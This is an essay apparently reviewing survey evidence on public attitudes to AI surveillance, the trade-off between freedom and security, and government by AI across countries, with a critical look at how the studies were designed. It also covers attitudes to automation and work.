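Approval of social credit systems is much higher than approval of facial recognition, at least in China, the only country that has them. In an online survey there in 2018, nearly 80% of respondents approved of the systems, 19% were neutral and 2% were opposed. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated, urban and older people. Educated city-dwellers seemed to see the systems as a source of benefits and a way to promote honest dealing, though they might be expected to worry most about privacy.

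Foreign critics who fear social credit as the start of an Orwellian society may be judging a different system from the one these respondents approved. There was no single national score. By 2022, provincial and local governments had 62 pilot schemes, some of them low-tech, and research suggests that social credit mainly targets businesses. A person who defies a court judgment can lose the right to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, while volunteering or giving to charity can earn rewards. Someone could approve of this system and still find a society with one all-seeing score dystopian.

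Approval also proved fragile when a government asked more of people. In 2020 the city of Suzhou introduced a "civility code" as part of its local scheme, but dropped the code within days after protests.

*Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) examines people who disapprove of these technologies rather than those who support them. It pools three surveys by the same firm, on social credit in 2018 (China only), facial recognition in 2019 (China, Germany, the UK and the US) and contact-tracing apps in 2020 (China, Germany and the US). Each survey had different respondents, so they don't measure how many people object to all three technologies. Kostka estimates that up to 10% of people in China, about 30% in Germany and roughly 20% in the UK and the US oppose a given technology. For facial recognition, the figures are 9% in China, 32% in Germany, 23% in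 the UK and 26% in the US.

A broader definition of doubt includes neutral answers, because Chinese respondents with doubts may prefer to sound neutral. For facial recognition, this raises the figure to 34% in China and 63% in Germany. But Germans have less reason to hide their doubts, and many who answered neutrally may have no opinion. Counting neutral answers as doubt only in China would put the Chinese figure (34%) slightly above the German one (32%). That assumption is extreme, since some Chinese respondents must be neutral too, but it shows how much the ranking depends on what a neutral answer means in a country where open dissent can be risky.

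Contact-tracing apps did not face more opposition where they were more intrusive. China's Health Code collected travel and medical data and gave each user a red, yellow or green code. People needed a green code to enter places such as shopping malls. Only 2% of Chinese respondents opposed contact-tracing apps. Germany's app was voluntary, used Bluetooth to register nearby phones, and had been changed many times to address privacy concerns, yet 27% of German respondents were opposed. Kostka suggests that the perceived health benefits raised acceptance in China. Chinese respondents may also have reported less opposition because they feared criticising an official policy during an emergency.

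Many opponents of AI surveillance seem to think that it does not work. The strongest predictor of opposition to social credit was the belief that it does not help make companies follow regulations, which multiplied the odds of opposition by about nine. Opponents of facial recognition in all four countries tended to doubt that it improves security. Distrust of the government was also associated with opposition. Someone who considers the cameras useless might accept them if they caught more criminals, but someone who expects the state to abuse them should be more alarmed the better they work. The headline percentages count both people, although only the second is close to judging the technology dystopian.

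### Newer evidence

The most useful new source is the 2024 module on digital societies from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research teams in many countries ask the same questions. According to ISSP's *News Archive*, the module's first international data became available in 2026 and cover 27 countries, including Germany, India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, South Africa, South Korea and the US. China and the UK are missing, so the data cannot update the comparison between China and Germany.

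ISSP's *Final Source Questionnaire 2024 Digital Societies I* (2023) asks whether the government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas and to monitor e-mails, social media content and other personal information exchanged online, as two separate questions. The first has the same four substantive answer options as its counterpart in the World Values Survey. The ISSP's 2016 round included similar questions, so researchers can check whether opinion has shifted in countries that took part both times. The questionnaire also has people rate their trust in parliament and the courts from 0 to 10, so researchers can test whether those who would deny the state these powers are mainly those who distrust the current one. Trust ratings can't fully explain opposition to these powers, since a person may trust the current government but worry about how a later one would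 use them.

In both democracies and autocracies, people's support for government technology seems to depend on how much they expect it to be abused. *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) found that awareness of possible misuse lowered support in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the US and Estonia. In Anthropic's interviews, however, worry about surveillance came up more than twice as often in Western Europe as in East Asia.

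Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, compared three ways of policing traffic. In the first, human operators watch the camera feeds. In the second, AI spots violations and identifies the vehicles and pedestrians involved, and officers act on the information. The third adds public shaming by displaying offenders' faces, names and ID details on roadside screens, as China has tried with jaywalkers. Each respondent rated all three on an acceptance scale that included the statements "Such systems should be illegal" and "I don't want this system in my city". The study came closer than most to asking what people would refuse, because these statements are much nearer to rejection than a question about worry.

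The 601 usable responses were split roughly equally between China, Europe and the US. Wang and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many people in any region would accept such cameras. They are better evidence of how the same people rank different systems. Chinese respondents were more accepting of both AI systems than Europeans or Americans, even after the researchers adjusted for age and gender, but respondents in all three regions liked public shaming least. If the researchers had asked only about "AI traffic cameras" in general, they would have found the regional difference but not this agreement.

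## Measuring willingness to trade freedom for security

The World Values Survey also tells respondents that most people consider both freedom and security important, then asks which they would put first if they had to choose. *Freedom or Security*, a small data project using the survey's seventh wave, reports that nearly 75% of Americans favoured freedom, the highest share of any country. Roughly 90% of people in China and Indonesia favoured security, as did about 60% in the European Union.

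Gloss (2024), in *Dilema*, gives a fuller breakdown for five countries from the same wave and puts the American figure somewhat lower.

| Country | Freedom | Security | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.5% | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| Germany | 43.2% | 53.4% | 3.4% |
| Netherlands | 40.7% | 48.2% | 11.1% |
| Czechia | 35.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% |
| Slovakia | 30.1% | 69.2% | 0.7% |

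Leaving out the Americans who gave no answer raises their figure for freedom only to about 71%. Different weighting of the sample might explain the rest, but 70% is the safer number to quote. The Chinese and Indonesian figures come only from *Freedom or Security*. Even if they were ten points too high, the share of people choosing security would still be more than 50 points higher in those countries than in the United States. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The World Database of Happiness lists a probability sample of 3,036 adults for China, in *European/World Values Survey (2021)*, and one of 3,200 in its entry for Indonesia. Both samples were interviewed in person.

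### What a choice between two words leaves out

When a survey question asks people to choose between freedom and security, someone who barely prefers security gives the same answer as someone who would give up every liberty for a little safety. The question doesn't specify how much of either is at stake or define the words, so people may take "security" to mean safe streets, a pension or a strong army. Herranz de Rafael and Fernández-Prados (2022), in *The Security Versus Freedom Dilemma*, argue that one has to ask of both words which kind, for whom, how much and for what purpose.

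The answer also depends heavily on what freedom is compared with. In the World Values Survey, 69.1% of Dutch respondents chose freedom over equality, but 40.7% chose it over security. It would therefore be a mistake to say that the Dutch do or don't put freedom first in general.

A scale, unlike a forced choice, can show how strongly people lean. Herranz de Rafael and Fernández-Prados analysed a 2016 survey in which interviewers asked 5,920 Spaniards to place themselves between 0 (full access to information, even if that means less security) and 10 (maximum security, even if that means less access to information). The average was 6.4, a mild lean towards security. A forced choice would probably have produced a clear majority for security. But this scale reduces freedom to access to information, so it reveals little about attitudes to being followed by cameras, which 84% of the same respondents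 considered good or very good.

People may also choose whichever of the two they feel they lack. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that societies turn towards freedom and self-expression as they become safer and richer. Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal* gives a similar account of the survey's findings, in which people tend to put physical and economic security before democracy while survival is uncertain. On this view, an Indonesian who chooses security might choose freedom if life were safer. The Spanish data fit this view loosely, since people who thought they were likely to become victims of crime leaned further towards security, but people who had been victims did not.

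Differences between generations point the same way, though weakly. Among Americans, 35.5% of those aged up to 29 chose security, compared with 22.1% of those aged 50 and over. In Slovakia, young people were more inclined than older people to choose freedom. Gloss suggests that terrorism, migration and the war in Ukraine have made security more pressing in the West, while young eastern Europeans have grown up with more freedom and comfort than their parents did. This is only a hypothesis, and these comparisons can't show that insecurity causes people to choose security. To show that, researchers need something that makes some people more insecure than others for reasons unrelated to their values.

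### What people would give up during COVID-19

The pandemic provided such a cause. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021 for *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*. Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries. A longer survey in March and April 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, which were not in the weekly one. Both used online panels run by Dynata, a consumer research company, and matched respondents to each country's population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. The samples are still opt-in and include too few people with very low incomes, though reweighting for this changed the results little.

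The questions named both a right and a reason for giving it up. People rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in a crisis like the current one to maintain the health and well-being of the whole society. Similar statements covered limiting other people's rights, giving the government access to personal data, letting it control the media, and suspending democratic procedures. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or higher as willing. The longer survey also asked about strong leaders, rule by experts, and restrictions on movement.

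At the start of the pandemic, 77% of respondents on average were willing to sacrifice their own rights. The share was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan, the lowest.

In some questions, respondents stated how many out of every 100 people in the country who would otherwise die of COVID-19 a policy would have to save before they supported it. The average answer was 49 for letting the government track the phones and contacts of people who had tested positive, and 55 for tracking everyone. These numbers are more useful for comparing policies than as literal thresholds. The average was 43 even for letting the government recommend staying at home, which suggests that many respondents drifted towards the middle of the scale.

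Alsan and colleagues checked in several ways whether the survey answers were meaningful. In the longer survey, they offered people a link to a contact-tracing app developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and just under half wanted it. Wanting the link is closer to behaviour than stating an opinion, but it doesn't show that people would run the app. They told a separate sample that one participant, chosen at random, would decide whether $1,000 of the researchers' money went to a civil liberties group such as Privacy International or Reporters Without Borders. Participants also chose whether the team should advertise real petitions against vaccine mandates, curfews and lockdowns. These choices correlated strongly with their survey answers. The donation is a fairly weak test of principle because participants weren't giving away their own money, but the correlation makes it less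 likely that they were ticking boxes without thinking.

### How fear changed the answers

To test whether fear makes people more willing to trade freedom for security, Alsan and colleagues needed differences in fear that did not come from people's politics or temperament. They measured "health insecurity", their term for worry about one's own or other people's health and about whether hospitals could cope.

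One source of variation was the death rate. The researchers compared weeks in which a region had unusually many COVID-19 deaths with other weeks, adjusting for national trends, earlier deaths and the restrictions in force. The other was an experiment in the longer survey, in which a random half of respondents outside China saw screens explaining how an infection spreads exponentially and overwhelms hospitals, and how distancing slows it. Chinese respondents took no part because China had contained its outbreak by then.

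The table shows how much the share of people willing to give up each right increased, in percentage points, when health insecurity rose by one standard deviation. If health insecurity follows a bell curve, that rise takes someone from the middle to a level that only about one person in six exceeds. The last column gives the difference between Chinese and American respondents in the longer survey.

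| Right given up | Effect estimated from local deaths | Effect estimated from the experiment | Gap between China and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rights and freedoms | 10.5 | 16.0 | 22.4 |
| Privacy protections | 12.9 | 20.3 | 39.3 |
| A free press | 17.4 | 21.1 | 42.2 |
| Democratic procedures | 22.9 | 13.8 | Not asked in China |

The best-known result comes from Alsan and colleagues, who combined related questions into indices. They found that a rise of one standard deviation in health insecurity shifted willingness to give up rights in general by 68% of the gap between the average Chinese and American respondent, and willingness to give up privacy by 83% of the gap.

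Suppose, for illustration, that the average American scores 50 on a 100-point scale of willingness to give up rights, and the average Chinese respondent scores 80. If that American became more frightened by one standard deviation, their score would rise by 68 to 83% of the 30-point gap, to between about 70 and 75. If a few weeks of bad news can frighten people that much, a gap between two countries in an ordinary survey need not reflect a deep difference in values.

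Alsan and colleagues offer a simple model of why. A person gives up a liberty when the risk they perceive exceeds a threshold, which can differ between liberties. Two publics with identical thresholds can answer differently if one perceives more risk. The thresholds are arguably what people mean by values, but a survey records only whether perceived risk exceeded the threshold at the time. The study can't show whether the frightened respondents only saw more risk or also lowered their thresholds.

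### Limits of the comparison with China

The 68 and 83% figures are at the high end of what the data support. The experimental effect was 52% of the national gap on the single question about privacy protections and 50% on the free press. The estimates from local deaths give lower shares, between 33 and 47%, although the two surveys measured health insecurity slightly differently. The privacy index is higher partly because it includes phone tracking, on which Chinese and American respondents did not differ much. "A third to four-fifths of the gap" would be a fairer summary than "almost all of it".

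The estimates are also imprecise. If we treat the national gap as exactly known, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 131% for the 68% estimate and about 40% to 126% for the 83% estimate.

The screens raised health insecurity by an average of only 0.128 standard deviations, and the researchers scaled the result up to a full standard deviation. The 16-point effect on people's own rights therefore corresponds to a difference of about 2 points between those who saw the screens and those who did not. The scaling assumes that the screens affected answers only through health insecurity, and that the effect grows in proportion to the increase in insecurity. The screens also slightly increased worry about the economy and about later misuse of personal data, but controlling for these worries hardly changed the estimates.

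A bigger difficulty is that even if fear could produce a gap as large as the one between China and the US, it probably didn't produce that one, since the Chinese outbreak was under control when the survey took place. Something else probably made Chinese respondents more willing to trade freedom for security, perhaps their values, trust in the government's handling of the crisis, or caution about what they told a survey. The researchers left out some questions about democracy in China because they were too sensitive to ask.

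In the experiment, fear had no detectable effect on willingness to accept border closures, advice to stay at home or arrests for going out. Between March and mid-June 2020, as cases and worry fell, willingness to sacrifice rights dropped by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation. These quick changes differ from adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options or information, and which may outlast the crisis that produced them.

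### Who was least willing

People with less money, less education or, in the United States, a history of racial exclusion were less willing to give up their rights. In the longer survey, respondents in the bottom quarter of incomes were 14 points less willing to do so than those in the top quarter, and people without a college degree were 7 points less willing than graduates. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, even though COVID-19 hit Black communities harder. Differences in worry about health did not explain the income and education gaps.

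The paper's abstract says this pattern holds in every country, which is slightly too strong. In the weekly survey, poorer people were less willing to trade freedom for security everywhere except Spain, and the researchers recorded race only in the United States. Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans have had to fight for their rights and have few other routes to political power, such as lobbying or donations. A national average can therefore overstate how acceptable a measure is to the people with the least protection against its abuse.

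Experience of repressive government had a similar effect. South Koreans who had fled the North during the Korean War, or had a close relative who did, were substantially less willing to give up rights. Germans born in the former East became less willing than western Germans as the pandemic went on. One might expect the opposite from the facial recognition survey, in which strong opposition was rarer in the East.

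*The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports a further experiment, with 8,206 respondents in five Western democracies. Randomly chosen respondents learned how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. They became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried that the losses would last. Their support for democratic procedures in general did not rise, although fear for health had lowered it in the earlier study. A pollster can therefore push answers in either direction by describing the danger or the remedy, and a question that describes only one will skew the result.

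### The objection that the trade-off is false

All of these questions assume that giving up freedom increases security, but critics say it often doesn't. *What Our Top Spy Doesn't Get*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites a poll in which people preferred security to privacy by 51% to 29%. It argues that people will naturally choose security when offered this false choice, "especially if you scare them first". The essay treats privacy as part of security, because a person whom the state can watch at will is not safe from the state. EUIdeas' *Security vs liberty* adds that emergency powers may only reassure people without making them safer, while protecting the institutions that hold those powers.

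Limits on surveillance might improve security. Privacy SOS argues that requiring investigators to persuade a judge keeps them from spending scarce resources on far-fetched leads. If so, someone who chooses "security" over "freedom" and someone who chooses the reverse could both favor the same policy.

The objection is strong against the two-word question, but it doesn't show that trade-offs never occur. Quarantine, for example, restricts movement and can slow an infection. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen observed in *Security and Freedom Concerns to be weighed against one another* (2012) that some trade-off has always been with us, since the FBI had investigative powers, though more limited ones, before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Anyone who accepts ordinary policing has accepted some loss of freedom for safety, so the disagreement is about particular powers and whether they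 work.

The questions about lives saved come closest to meeting the objection, because they make the benefit explicit and let people demand more of it. But respondents still have to accept that tracking saves someone. A better question would describe a specific power, such as a city's right to follow any resident by camera, and state who holds it and when it expires. Researchers would vary the benefit at random. Some respondents would read that independent studies found the power had no effect on violent crime, others that it reduced violent crime by a tenth or by half. Respondents would also read about any less intrusive measure with the same effect, and say how much of the stated benefit they believed.

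If approval fell sharply when the benefit was zero, disagreement about cameras would mostly be about facts. That would fit the earlier finding that many opponents of AI surveillance doubt that it works. If people still approved, they would have to want the cameras for some other reason, perhaps reassurance.

Such a question also needs an answer for people who would refuse any trade. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, argues that even where liberty and security do conflict, most of the freedoms at stake are protected by rights, which a society may not simply trade away. Alsan and colleagues' scale ran from 0 to 100 lives, so someone with this view would have to answer 100 and would look the same as someone willing to accept tracking if it saved everybody.

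### How far pandemic findings apply to AI

The findings on phone tracking carry over best, because digital monitoring imposes on people in much the same way whether it is used to find infections or suspects. They give good reason to expect that a frightening event, such as a terrorist attack or a serious AI accident, would raise approval of monitoring for a while. Anyone comparing two countries should therefore check what happened in each shortly before the survey.

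The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. In 2020 people could see the death toll every week, the restrictions were obviously connected to the threat, and most people expected them to end. A city that installs face-matching cameras may keep them for decades, and residents may never learn whether the cameras prevented anything. The virus was also separate from the government, so people who feared it could turn to the government for protection. With AI surveillance, many people fear the operator. More fear could make them less willing to give up freedom, as it did when Alsan and colleagues told Westerners about restrictions abroad.

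Other kinds of insecurity may not affect people's willingness to give up rights the way fear for their health does. In the weekly survey, people who worried more about their household's finances were, if anything, slightly less willing to sacrifice rights. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that people who fear losing their jobs to AI would accept more control in return for protection.

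Tegmark's "1984" scenario is a harder case because a human surveillance state protects people from the danger of AI. Respondents whose health insecurity rose became more favourable to a strong leader who does not have to bother with elections, and to letting experts decide instead of the government. It is not known whether fear of AI would have the same effect. A survey experiment could test this by describing the danger to half of a probability sample, then asking everyone whether they would accept living in the surveillance state.

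## Comparing attitudes to decisions and government by AI

Many people think an AI could make better decisions than their politicians, but very few want an AI to make decisions for them. Most of the evidence comes from two series of surveys, one by IE University in Spain and the other by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which collects public opinion on AI for companies and governments. Both are more useful for showing how much answers depend on the question than for ranking countries.

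### Giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm

In January 2019, IE University's Center for the Governance of Change polled 2,500 European adults. A quarter of them, and about a third in the Netherlands, Germany and the UK, said they would prefer AI to politicians for important decisions about running their country. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* lists the countries polled as the UK, Spain, Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands, while IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* adds Portugal.

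Diego Rubio, who then directed the center, thought the answers probably reflected growing mistrust of politicians. Yet the same respondents wanted politicians to keep control of technology. Seventy percent called for strong measures to limit automation and protect jobs, even if that slowed technological progress.

Two years later the center asked a different question. It asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, NBC Washington reports. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. The results by country come from Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021).

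| Country | Majority view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
| Estonia | 56% in favour |
| Germany | 54% against |
| Netherlands | 56% against |
| United States | 60% against |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |

The three countries that most supported government by AI in 2019 were the most opposed of the European countries listed in 2021. British support barely moved, from about a third to 31%, but support elsewhere must have risen enormously if the two questions measured the same thing. The 2019 average was 25%, with three countries at about 33%, so the others, including Spain and Italy, must have averaged about 20% if each country counted equally. Support in Spain and Italy is unlikely to have doubled or tripled in two years, so the change of question is probably the main reason for the apparent rise.

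The 2021 question also combined two proposals, so someone who wanted fewer politicians could say yes without much enthusiasm for the AI. Another result from that year makes this more plausible. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that only a third of Europeans would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide their welfare payments or approve a work visa. People who trusted algorithms to make laws would presumably also trust them to approve a visa. More likely, many respondents had a lower opinion of members of parliament than of civil servants.

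The gap between China and the United States is at least 35 points. With around 250 people per country, the margin of error for a random sample would be about 6 points on each figure, so chance can't explain a gap that large, though it could easily turn the German majority into a minority. But the question asked Americans to give up more than it asked of Chinese respondents. Americans elect their members of Congress directly and would lose that vote if an AI held the seat, whereas Chinese citizens do not vote directly for deputies to the National People's Congress.

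In 2024, IE University's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections* reported that 34% of Europeans under 35 would trust an AI-powered app to vote for candidates on their behalf. The university's *European Tech Insights 2025* surveyed 3,010 members of online panels in ten European countries and found that 90.3% preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. The share was at least 84% in every country. IE University writes new questions each year, so its surveys can't show a trend.

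This question is about a boss rather than a government, but it has two advantages over the earlier ones. It stipulates that the AI is flawless, which removes incompetence as a reason to refuse, at least for respondents who accept the premise. It also doesn't mention politicians, so nobody could use it to complain about them.

### Who takes part in the Global Dialogues

CIP surveys roughly 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries for every round of its Global Dialogues. Each round has its own theme. The fourth, in 2025, was about relationships between people and AI, and the ninth, in 2026, was about democracy.

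Participants come from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research online. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. They were unusually urban and digitally engaged, and 67% were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project said the round was not a nationally representative poll, but it has been less careful in its publicity. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe".

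*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), a paper by a CIP researcher, offers a way to check that description. The index compares each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population, adds up the differences, halves the total and subtracts it from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. If the world consisted of two equal groups and a sample was 80% one and 20% the other, each difference would be 0.3 and the score would be 0.7.

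The first seven rounds scored 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but only 0.34 when Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together. The low score is partly unavoidable, because 1,000 people can't fill the roughly 2,700 groups in the right proportions, and the best possible score for a sample of that size is about 0.79.

Weighting can correct some of the imbalance by counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily, but the results then depend on fewer people. Hadfield calculates that an average round, weighted by country, gender and age, is about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. That gives a worldwide percentage a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. Weighting also can't represent groups with no participants.

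### Which results are counts and which are predictions

The sessions take place on Remesh, an online platform that mixes ordinary survey questions with open ones. For an open question, participants answer in their own words and then vote on other participants' answers. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes two kinds of vote, which Remesh requests in equal numbers and at random. Participants either say whether they agree with an answer or choose between two answers.

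Participants can't vote on a thousand statements in a few minutes, so most of the possible votes are never cast. Remesh trains a model on the existing votes to predict the rest. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that the platform combines the completed table of votes with participants' demographic details to calculate each group's agreement with each statement. The agreement figures for subgroups are therefore based largely on predicted votes.

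Suppose 1,000 people each write one statement and vote on 20 others. Each statement then receives about 20 real votes, and about two of them come from a region with 100 participants. The other 98 or so votes attributed to that region are predictions.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) cites a reported accuracy of 75 to 80% for these predictions. But a model can predict most individual votes correctly and still misrepresent the group's views. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly but lowers the approval of one popular proposal from 80% to 40%, because its errors fall mostly on that proposal.

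Lequeu and colleagues also imagine two groups with opposite views on two proposals. A model that predicts 50% support from everyone is equally inaccurate for both groups, so it passes a standard fairness check even though its predictions erase their disagreement. They then tested several prediction methods on four real consultations, with about 90,000 participants and a million votes. Methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved patterns of agreement. None of these consultations was a Global Dialogue, so the size of any distortion in the Global Dialogues is unknown.

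The best-known Global Dialogues percentages seem unaffected by this problem because they come from questions with fixed answers, such as whether an AI should ever set a criminal sentence, and Remesh can count those answers. The problem affects findings about shared reasons. For instance, CIP reports that at least 45% of every demographic group agreed with a participant's statement that humans should make the decisions because humans, unlike AI, have to live with them. For a small group, the percentage may be based on very few real votes.

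### Where the 58% belongs

CIP has reported one of its most quoted figures, 58%, in two incompatible ways. *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives, and that 37% agree that AI could make better decisions.

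The share of respondents who thought AI could make better decisions is almost certainly 37 or 38%. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, and 38% thought AI could decide better. Agnew, CIP's research director, gives 37% for better decisions and 56.6% for trust in chatbots, and CIP's post on the ninth round gives 36.6% for better decisions. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* adds that agreement on better decisions rose only slightly from round to round between March and August 2025, which is inconsistent with a jump to 58%. That page may also have started the confusion, because it puts a paragraph about better decisions under a heading about trusting chatbots more than representatives.

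The 58% is the share who trust chatbots, not the share who trust them more than their representatives. It includes people who trust their representatives just as much or more. Since only 28% trust elected officials, at least 30% must trust chatbots but not elected officials. The share who trust chatbots more could be well above 30%, but calculating it requires each person's answers to both questions.

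### Comparison, assistance and consent

The results seem to conflict even when each number is matched to the right question. The first three rows below come from 2025, and the others come from the 2026 round on democracy.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust my AI chatbot to act in my best interests | 58% |
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than my government representatives | 37% |
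| An AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | 28% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than humans | 70.6% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |
| For community decisions, I would most like an AI to help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
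| For community decisions, I would most like a human to decide on my behalf | 8.4% |
| For community decisions, I would most like an AI to decide on my behalf | 3.7% |

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the answers each question allowed. Although 65.8% would never let an AI decide the rules, about 34% did not go that far, which is close to the 37% who think AI could decide better and not far above the 28% who would let it override rules. The 3.7% is so much lower because people were choosing their favourite arrangement from a list. It excludes anyone who could tolerate decisions by AI but would rather have its help and decide for themselves.

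The rest of the conflict comes from treating three attitudes as one. Saying that AI could make better decisions than one's representatives only compares the two, and many participants expect little from their representatives. Only 28% trusted elected officials to act in their interests. In the 2026 round, 48.7% said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. A person can think an AI would do better than the local council and still not want either to decide without them.

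Distrust of politicians doesn't make people favour every political use of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about its use of AI. This is compatible with Rubio's explanation of the 2019 survey. Someone who distrusts the government has reason to like an AI that replaces politicians, because it takes power from them, and to fear an AI that the government uses, because it can give the government more power.

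Wanting help from AI is a separate attitude, and by far the most common of the three in the 2026 round. In that round, 77.2% of participants thought they would be more likely to get involved in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what it would mean for their household. More participants chose AI help than human help in all four areas CIP listed, including spending local taxes (47.8% to 28.0%) and local services (46.7% to 35.8%).

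Far fewer people consent to being ruled by AI. Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, most people answered "never" to the questions about sentences and rules. If they accepted that assumption, their objection was about who has the right to decide, and a more capable AI would not remove it. But some may have refused because they didn't believe the assumption, and better evidence of accuracy might matter to them.

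Few participants wanted a human to decide for them either. Most apparently wanted to keep the decision for themselves, so the 3.7% figure is weak evidence of hostility to AI in particular. Among the few who would hand the decision over, more than twice as many chose a human as an AI. The wording "community decisions" probably matters too, because people may insist on a personal say over a local park but be content to leave tax law to a parliament.

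The boundary between assistance and rule is blurry. About 31% were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with an AI representing those arguments, but only 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer meeting. An AI that applies rules is already making decisions about people, and people who rely on it for every small matter may end up with something close to government by AI without having agreed to it. CIP warns that this kind of surrender could become the default.

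Of all these answers, the rejection of an AI that sets the rules, by 65.8%, comes closest to a dystopian judgment, because such an AI is the central feature of Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator". The share among adults worldwide may well be higher, since the participants were mostly young people who spend a lot of time online, and younger people in IE University's 2021 survey were significantly more open to algorithms in parliament. But participants judged only this one feature, without being told what the rules would be or whether people could appeal against them or switch the AI off.

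### How far countries differ

The Global Dialogues can't show which countries are most willing to accept rule by AI. The 2026 round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, and even a random sample of 16 would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Grouping the participants into the 22 world regions that Hadfield uses would leave about 50 in each, with a margin of about 14 points. Comparing continents is more feasible, but each continent includes very different countries, and participants may be less typical of the population in places where few people are online.

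Covering more countries makes a sample more representative of the world, but it doesn't make the figure for any one country more reliable. Hadfield found that the World Values Survey is less representative than the Global Dialogues by country, gender and age (scoring 0.20 against 0.34), mainly because each wave covers fewer countries. But its samples are so large that an average wave is as precise as a random sample of 5,695 people. The World Values Survey is therefore the better choice for comparing individual countries, such as China and Germany, despite its lower score.

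Other surveys suggest that countries differ a lot over particular uses of AI. The Ipsos survey showed that Indians are far more comfortable than French people with AI screening job applicants. In IE University's 2025 survey, nearly a third of Estonians would let an AI manage their savings and investments, compared with 7.6% of people in the Netherlands.

In the few available comparisons, publics disagree less about handing authority to AI altogether. Support for a human boss over a flawless AI ranged only from 84 to 95% across the ten European countries. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports surveys in the UK and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted giving democratic decisions to machines.

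These comparisons leave out China, the country where support for algorithms in parliament was highest. In 2021, 75% of Chinese respondents would have given some parliamentary seats to an AI. The question did not establish whether they wanted an AI to make the final decisions or only thought it would do the job better than current members.

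## Comparing attitudes to automation and a future with less work

The eighth Global Dialogue, in 2026, asked people which of two societies they would prefer if AI handled most tasks, and more chose the one with guaranteed jobs than the one with a guaranteed income. Most surveys on AI and work instead ask people to forecast how many jobs will be lost. People in poorer countries tend to be less gloomy about AI's effect on employment, but they worry more about losing their own jobs.

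### Guaranteed jobs or a guaranteed income

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP)'s *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% of participants preferred a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", in which people would still work but with shorter hours and better conditions, while 39% preferred a "Guaranteed Income Society", in which work would no longer be central. CIP ran the dialogue with the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the wealth from AI. It recruited 1,041 people in 64 countries through Prolific, which it also used in other rounds.

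In every region with a substantial number of participants, more people preferred jobs than the income. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, though those who also disliked their current job were split about evenly. CIP treats North America as an exception because the lead for jobs was smaller there, 47.2% to 40.8%. But if about 100 of the participants were North American, that 6-point lead would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so North Americans may prefer jobs as much as people elsewhere do, or may even prefer the income.

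The overall lead is also fairly uncertain. Its margin of error would be about 6 points in a random sample of this size, but about 13 points, as large as the lead, at the precision Hadfield calculated for earlier rounds.

As with Tegmark's scenarios, people who prefer one society don't necessarily reject the other, so the reasons they gave are better evidence of what they would refuse than their choice is.

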